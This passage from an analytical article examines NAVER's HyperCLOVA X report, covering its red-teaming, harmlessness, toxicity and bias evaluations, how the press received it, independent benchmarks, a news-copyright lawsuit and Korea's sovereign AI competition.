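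1. An annotator received a topic and a general type of attack, such as role-play or a false premise, and put the same question to several HyperCLOVA X models at once.
2. The annotator scored each answer from 0 to 7. Between equally safe answers, the more helpful one got the higher overall score.
3. If no answer was perfect, the annotator wrote a better one. The guidelines asked for objective information or a safe alternative where possible, instead of a flat refusal.
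4. The conversation continued from the most harmful answer, for up to seven turns.

The scores gave ranked pairs for the reward model, and the rewritten answers became examples for instruction tuning. Continuing from the worst answer is sensible because it collects corrections for conversations that have already started to go wrong. The team required annotators to pass a Korean comprehension test and let them change roles or stop at any time because the work can be distressing.

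### The "harmlessness" score

The Asia Business Daily reported HCX-L's early-2024 harmlessness score of 67.32 as the highest among the models compared, six to seven points above LLaMA 2. The team calculated it from two English tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. BOLD gives the model the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about social groups, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rates the toxicity of what the model adds. The formula is

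truthfulness × (1 − toxicity) = 69.52 × (1 − 0.0317) = 67.32.

Toxicity had little effect on the scores. It ranged only from 0.0317 to 0.0548 across the ten models, lowering each score by between 3% and 5.5%, while truthfulness ranged from 42.59 to 69.52. If HCX-L had been as toxic as LLaMA 2 70b, the most toxic of the ten on BOLD, it would still have scored 65.7, compared with LLaMA's 60.5.

Neither test is in Korean, and neither includes dangerous requests, so a model could comply with every dangerous request and keep its score. These tests are an example of a wider problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability, so developers can present a more capable model as a safer one. I wouldn't read 67.32 as evidence about harm.

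### Human ratings

The human evaluation is much more relevant. NAVER's red teamers attacked the models in Korean and rated their answers to the same prompts from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe), over 339 sessions with 1,695 turns. A second test used 305 attack dialogues that the team had kept out of training. It had translated and revised them from a public English set by the AI company Anthropic. These are the early-2024 results:

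| | HCX-S | HCX-L | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average safety rating (0 to 7) | 4.21 | 3.82 | 4.23 |
| Attack success rate | 5.93% | 7.42% | not given |

HCX-S and GPT-4 scored about the same. HCX-L scored about 0.4 points lower than both, and this gap is probably real, since it is about three standard errors even if each session counts as only one observation. The difference in attack success, roughly 18 dialogues against 23, also favors HCX-S but is too small to mean much by itself. Without a figure for GPT-4, it is hard to say whether a success rate of 6% or 7% was good for the time.

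HCX-L scored higher than HCX-S on harmlessness, 67.32 to 62.08, but the people who attacked the two models preferred HCX-S. The team does not explain the larger model's lower rating. One possibility is that a more capable model gives more detailed help when an attack works.

The comparison with GPT-4 may also favour NAVER. The raters were its own red teamers, and the company had trained its models on answers written to its own principles. The report's appendix prints an exchange in which a user proposes eating lunch without a disliked colleague. GPT-4 agreed and asked where to eat, which earned it a 1. HCX-L got a 6 for a long reply about respect and dialogue. Other people might reasonably have preferred something in between. (HCX-L had the top rating in both exchanges printed there, although its average was the lowest, so they aren't representative.)

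### Toxicity

To measure toxicity in English, the team gave each of seven models 500 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. HCX-L had the second-lowest average score, 0.055, behind SOLAR's 0.046. HCX-S had the fifth-lowest, 0.080.

The Korean results were worse. The team took 1,000 items from KOLD, a collection of Korean news and YouTube comments, and gave each model a title and the first half of a comment to complete. The toxicity figures below, from early 2024, cover only completions written in Korean. "Clearly toxic" means a score above 0.5.

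| Model | Completions in Korean | Average toxicity | Clearly toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCX-S | 100% | 0.163 | 2.4% |
| HCX-L | 100% | 0.145 | 0.5% |
| KORani 13b | 100% | 0.133 | 0.8% |
| Falcon 7b | 47.6% | 0.132 | 1.7% |
| EEVE 10.8b | 99.9% | 0.116 | 0% |
| Qwen1.5 7b | 55.3% | 0.106 | 0.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7b | 2.6% | 0.089 | 3.9% |

NAVER's two models had the highest average toxicity of the seven. One of the team's two explanations is that Perspective API works poorly in Korean and scores the same content higher in Korean than in English. Studies of other languages make this plausible. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective API wrongly rates German as more toxic. In a small check for *From One to Many* (2024), 34 of 50 hateful sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that when prompts were translated into 13 languages, including Korean,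 some languages consistently scored higher than others.

A general bias against Korean in the scorer could explain why scores were higher in Korean than in English, but not why NAVER's models scored worst, because every completion in the table is in Korean and went through the same scorer.

The other explanation is that the rivals scored lower for toxicity because they ignored the context or wrote bad Korean. This has some merit. SOLAR's average is based on only about 26 completions, and in one printed example KORani drifted from a political quarrel to same-sex marriage. In the same example, though, HCX-S completed a commenter's call for a slap and scored 0.42 for toxicity, while HCX-L objected to the violent language and scored 0.08. The team did not measure coherence, so the explanation is supported only by two printed examples.

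The defence seems fair for HCX-L, since only 5 of its 1,000 completions were clearly toxic, fewer than KORani's 8. It is weaker for HCX-S, which produced 24. This order is the reverse of the human ratings, perhaps because completing a stranger's rude comment is a different task from answering a hostile question.

### Social bias

The team tested for bias with BBQ, which covers American stereotypes in English, and KoBBQ, its Korean counterpart. Each question describes two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them behaved badly. Questions come in an ambiguous version, where the text doesn't give enough information to tell and the right answer is "unknown", and a clear version, where the text contains the answer.

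Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the errors follow a stereotype. *KoBBQ* (2023), the paper that introduced the Korean test, therefore also defines a "diff-bias" score. For ambiguous questions, this is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it. It can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The team ran 1,000 KoBBQ questions with three variants of each and five prompts, 15,000 runs in all, with these early-2024 results:

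| Model | Ambiguous: accuracy | Ambiguous: diff-bias | Clear: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCX-L | 73.74% | 0.197 | 95.40% |
| Qwen1.5 7b | 42.68% | 0.120 | 78.52% |
| SOLAR 10.7b | 41.03% | 0.232 | 90.06% |
| HCX-S | 39.50% | 0.303 | 92.26% |
| Falcon 7b | 33.00% | 0.006 | 34.14% |
| KORani 13b | 32.60% | 0.013 | 36.87% |
| EEVE 10.8b | 27.24% | 0.217 | 86.37% |

HCX-L was by far the most accurate model, but it still named one of the two people in about a quarter of the ambiguous cases. Judging from its diff-bias score, roughly 23% of its answers in those cases followed the stereotype and 3% went against it. HCX-S had the highest diff-bias of the seven models. Falcon and KORani look unbiased mainly because their answers were close to random.

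The seven models also make for an easy comparison, and 73.74% was not a leading score for the time. In tests from August and September 2023, *KoBBQ* reports 96.5% accuracy on ambiguous questions for GPT-4 and 86.0% for NAVER's own chat service, CLOVA X. These scores are only roughly comparable with HCX-L's because the samples and prompts differed, and HCX-L's accuracy varied a lot with the prompt (a standard deviation of 13 points). CLOVA X also got only 77.5% of the clear questions right, so it may have answered "unknown" too often.

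In English, HCX-L had the best accuracy on clear BBQ questions, at 96.65%. On ambiguous ones it scored 85.37%, behind SOLAR's 91.67%.

Later work casts doubt on how much such multiple-choice tests reveal. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, had ten models continue stories built from the same kind of scenarios, then checked whether the characters ended up in stereotyped roles. In Korean, a later HyperCLOVA X model, HCX-003, wrote neutral stories 55% of the time. Its share of stereotyped stories was 19 percentage points higher than its share of counter-stereotyped ones, a mid-range gap between those of GPT-3.5 (13 points) and GPT-4o (25). Models with lower bias scores on the multiple-choice questions did not tend to write less biased stories in either language.

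## How was the report received, and what did later tests and events show?

In its announcement of 4 April 2024, NAVER presented the report as evidence of HyperCLOVA X's "Superiority Over Global Models, Open Source AI, and Translators". The announcement gave rankings without scores, which made some results look better than they were. NAVER reported that HyperCLOVA X came first in Korean and second in English among four models, but left out that GPT-4 had beaten it in English by nearly nine points. For translation, NAVER listed its first places from English into Korean and between Korean and Japanese, but omitted Korean to Chinese, where GPT-4 and Google's translator both did much better. NAVER also described its red teaming but gave no safety results.

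NAVER wrongly stated in its announcement that it had measured Korean proficiency with six tests, including MMLU and AGIEval, which are in English. The report's Korean average uses three tests and its English average uses three others, so the writer probably merged the two lists.

Kang Min Yoo was more measured than the headline, saying the tests confirmed that AI made for one region or culture "can achieve a certain level of proficiency in multiple languages". That is a fair description of the results. Nako Sung made the commercial case, saying NAVER would use what it had learned to "craft hyperscale AI tailored to the needs of diverse regions and countries".

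### Press coverage

Five weeks before the report appeared, Korean newspapers had reported a win over GPT-4. On 27 February 2024, NAVER announced that HyperCLOVA X had outperformed AI from OpenAI and Google on KMMLU. It had beaten GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro overall, but GPT-4 had a better overall score. HyperCLOVA X led GPT-4 only on the Korea-specific questions, by about two out of 645. NAVER said that roughly a fifth of KMMLU is Korea-specific, but those 645 questions make up less than 2% of the test.

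The headlines left out these qualifications. *HyperCLOVA X surpasses GPT-4 in Korean AI evaluation* (Lee, 2024) and *Naver HyperCLOVA X Surpasses ChatGPT in Korean Performance Evaluation* (Asia Business Daily) both followed NAVER's announcement closely. Neither article gave GPT-4's overall score or quoted anyone outside NAVER. Both credited KMMLU to an independent research team, HAE-RAE, without mentioning that NAVER had helped develop it, which NAVER had disclosed.

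The April report received little independent comment. In Korea, the Asia Business Daily reported the harmlessness score as a safety result. Abroad, AI-SCHOLAR, a site that summarises research papers, covered the report. NAVER Cloud itself wrote the Futurium series. The more useful evidence comes from researchers who ran the model for their own purposes.

### Tests by other researchers

KULTURE Bench, a December 2024 test of Korean culture, has three multiple-choice tasks. In one, the model fills a gap in a news passage with a four-character idiom. These idioms often come from old stories, so the words alone don't reveal their meaning. The other two tasks are to restore a missing line of a poem from a school textbook and to match an article to its headline. The developers, from Yonsei University and the company Tutorus Labs, tested NAVER's chat service CLOVA X along with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and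 the Chinese model Tiangong.

Son and Kim (2024), in *생성형 AI 모델의 한국문화 이해 능력 평가 방법에 관한 연구*, a study of how well AI models understand Korean culture, used real exams instead. (This is not the Son who led the work on KMMLU.) They gave eight models 431 questions from five exams, including a history exam and the licence exam for domestic travel guides. These are the 2024 results from both studies:

| Task | Questions | HyperCLOVA X | GPT-4 |
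| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KULTURE Bench: idioms | 1,631 | 69.12% | 51.50% |
| KULTURE Bench: poetry | 453 | 37.75% | 45.70% |
| KULTURE Bench: headlines | 1,500 | 92.77% | 89.68% |
| Exam: Korean language (KBS) | 88 | 49% | 47% |
| Exam: Korean for foreigners (TOPIK) | 203 | 89% | 89% |
| Exam: Korean history | 40 | 53% | 43% |
| Exam: domestic travel guide | 50 | 70% | 54% |
| Exam: civil service, grade 9 | 50 | 72% | 80% |

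HyperCLOVA X's large lead on idioms fits the report's finding that it did far better than GPT-4 on Korean vocabulary. The developers checked 50 of its correct idiom answers and found sound reasoning in 96% of them, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5. They didn't run this check on GPT-4. Poetry was hard for every model, and GPT-4 scored highest, at 45.70%. The developers also gave small samples of the questions to 40 students, half of them postgraduates in Korean studies, and both groups did better than the models.

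The idiom and headline scores may overstate HyperCLOVA X's ability, because both tasks use real Korean news articles and NAVER had trained its 2021 model partly on news. If HyperCLOVA X was trained on some of the same articles, which nobody outside NAVER can check, it could have reproduced the missing idiom or the headline from its training data.

The exam results are much closer, with HyperCLOVA X answering 315 of the 431 questions correctly and GPT-4 answering 305, a difference that could easily be chance. Eight of the ten extra correct answers came from the travel guide exam, which is mainly about Korean geography. In Son and Kim's table, GPT-4 tied HyperCLOVA X on the exam for foreigners and beat it on the civil service exam, although they state in their abstract that HyperCLOVA X was best in every area. The open models were clearly behind. The best of the six, a version of SOLAR that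 a Lotte company had trained further, got 235 right, though Son and Kim had considered only open models of up to about 13 billion parameters.

A third test came from inside NAVER and was less flattering. Park and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Generative AI with Korean Educational Standards*, introduced KoNET, a set of 2,377 questions from Korea's school-equivalency exams and its college entrance exam. Every question is an image. Models that could read only text received it through NAVER's text-recognition software, and models that could process images got both the image and the recognised text. The HyperCLOVA X models date from September 2024, five months after the report:

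| Model | Text only | With images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 70.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 66.4 | 73.3 |

On text questions, HyperCLOVA X was level with GPT-4o and five points behind Claude. On the college entrance exam, the hardest part of KoNET, HyperCLOVA X scored 51.2, GPT-4o 52.5 and Claude 60.5. On questions given as images, HyperCLOVA X was more than nine points behind GPT-4o overall when the models had text-recognition software. Without the software, the two were about level, with HyperCLOVA X at 75.2 and GPT-4o at 74.9. GPT-4o evidently had more trouble reading Korean in images than answering the questions.

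Son and Kim cite NAVER's report only to identify or describe the model, as do Park and Kim. The KULTURE Bench paper cites the 2021 HyperCLOVA paper instead. None of the three teams repeated the report's tests.

By mid-2025, newer models had far surpassed the KMMLU scores of early 2024. NAVER's own models improved too, and Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils ‘Omni Model’* reported top college entrance exam scores for the models NAVER released in December 2025. NAVER still advertises the two-question lead over GPT-4 on its product page, without mentioning how small it is. It also claims there that HyperCLOVA X learned from 6,500 times more Korean data than GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training data, so it is unclear how NAVER could know.

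### Stanford's count of Korean models

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI released its 2024 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, less than two weeks after NAVER published its report. According to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report*, the index credited the United States with 109 foundation models in 2023, China with 20, Britain with eight and the United Arab Emirates with four. (A foundation model is a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) It credited South Korea with none, although NAVER had unveiled HyperCLOVA X in August 2023.

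The count caused an outcry. Korea's science ministry and some experts questioned the data, according to *Where is our AI command center?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily column. Ha Jung-woo, who headed AI research at NAVER Cloud, objected that the index relied on a paper that had missed many major models, and pointed out that HyperCLOVA had nearly 100 citations. His reply appears in a blog's English repost, *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director* (2024), which also includes Stanford's caution that it might have left out Korean and Chinese models.

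Ha's objection seems right as far as it goes. NAVER had a foundation model, so Stanford's count of zero reflects its sources more than the state of Korean AI. But not everyone in Korea sided with the industry. *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI*, a September 2024 opinion piece from Dr. Kim's Network, argued that high scores on Korean benchmarks had not brought Korean companies recognition or influence abroad. It contrasted them with start-ups such as Mistral, which had grown through distinctive technology and open releases. HyperCLOVA X was a closed model, which made it easy to criticize on these grounds.

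### The dispute over news articles

NAVER's silence about its training data became a legal matter. In December 2023, the Korean Broadcasters Association notified NAVER and other companies that they needed permission to train AI on news. It later asked NAVER twice for compensation, and also asked where the training data came from, which the association says NAVER refused to disclose. *Broadcasters sue Naver for copyright violations* (Lee, 2025) reports that South Korea's three terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued in January 2025. They accuse NAVER of using their articles to train HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X, in breach of copyright and unfair competition law.

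In December 2023, the newspapers' association instead asked Korea's competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, to act. The OECD's *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage* (2025) records that the association filed a complaint over the same two models in 2025.

NAVER has mostly argued that it had the right to use the articles. It had earlier called such training fair use, though Lee reports that it has since stopped using news without consent. At the first hearing, in September 2025, it relied on its terms of service and its content agreements with the broadcasters. It also complained that the broadcasters had not identified which articles it allegedly infringed, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Hearing in AI Lawsuit Between Three Major Broadcasters and Naver*. That complaint is awkward because NAVER is the one party that knows what was in the training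 data. The judges still asked for more effort to specify the works, and noted that copyright does not cover plain reporting of current affairs.

The broadcasters and Naver finished their arguments on 1 December 2026. The broadcasters first asked for 200 million won each, but now estimate their loss at 41.0 to 47.7 billion won, based on the cost of producing news and a Korean study on how to price news for AI. *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the court will rule on 4 February 2027. The ruling will be the first Korean judgment on whether an AI company may train on a news organisation's work without permission.

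### The government's sovereign AI programme

The report offered HyperCLOVA X as an example for countries that want sovereign AI. The South Korean government later set up a competition to develop sovereign AI models, and NAVER Cloud led one of the five teams. In December 2025, NAVER (2025) announced the team's first results, HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni and HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. Both are open models, unlike HCX-L and HCX-S.

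The larger model soon drew criticism over its vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into numbers the language model can work with. Critics noticed that the encoder resembled the one in Alibaba's Qwen models, and NAVER acknowledged that it had used Qwen's. The Korean technology outlet Digital Today explains that the science ministry wanted domestic models whose makers had done everything from design to pretraining. Fine-tuning a foreign model did not qualify.

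The ministry announced the first round of results on 15 January 2026. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, benchmarks counted for 40% of the score, expert review for 35% and user tests for 25%. The ministry had planned to drop one team but eliminated two, NAVER Cloud and the last-placed NC AI, the AI arm of the game company NCSoft. Digital Today reports that NAVER's model had passed the benchmark stage but failed on originality because of the encoder's weights. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, the company behind SOLAR, went through.

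NAVER replied that it respected the government's judgment and would keep working on its AI. The ministry planned to recruit another team and let the eliminated teams apply, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), but NAVER said it was not considering a second bid.

SemiAnalysis points out in NAVER's defence that the encoders are separate neural networks. This is reasonable, since the dispute was about how the model processes images, not its ability in Korean. But the ministry had set a rule about foreign weights, and NAVER had used some. The decision does not cast doubt on the 2024 models, which handled only text and were pretrained by NAVER itself.

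Stanford's AI Index applied a different standard and recognized NAVER's 32B Think, which the Korean government had rejected as insufficiently Korean. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* reported that the index had listed one Korean model in 2025, from LG. For 2026 Stanford first listed five and then agreed to raise the number to eight, including 32B Think, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. The listing gave NAVER the recognition Ha had wanted.

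### The partnership with Nvidia

In June 2026 NAVER went much further in using foreign technology. It became the first Korean member of the Nemotron Coalition, a group that helps the American chipmaker Nvidia develop its open Nemotron models. Nvidia announced that NAVER was developing HyperCLOVA X further by fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra on NAVER's own data. In July, Nvidia said the HyperCLOVA X models were "to be based on" Nemotron 3 Ultra.

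NAVER Cloud (2026) said that frontier models were becoming harder for a company to build alone, because they need so much data, stable training and careful evaluation. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the 2021 HyperCLOVA. A fine-tuned version would normally keep that size, but Nvidia would have done most of its pretraining.

EEVE's developers had taken a similar approach, with good results. It may well be the better choice for NAVER's customers, who care more about how well a model works than where its weights came from. But a HyperCLOVA X fine-tuned from Nemotron would not count as a domestic model under the ministry's rules.

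A HyperCLOVA X model based on Nemotron could still count as sovereign under a looser definition that NAVER Cloud itself had used. In the Futurium series, the company described sovereign AI as letting a country or company "fully own and control its data under its policy". A customer can have that with an adapted foreign model if it runs on infrastructure the customer trusts. Nvidia and NAVER are now selling this kind of sovereign AI abroad, with Nemotron-based HyperCLOVA X models as a platform for projects in Europe and the Middle East.
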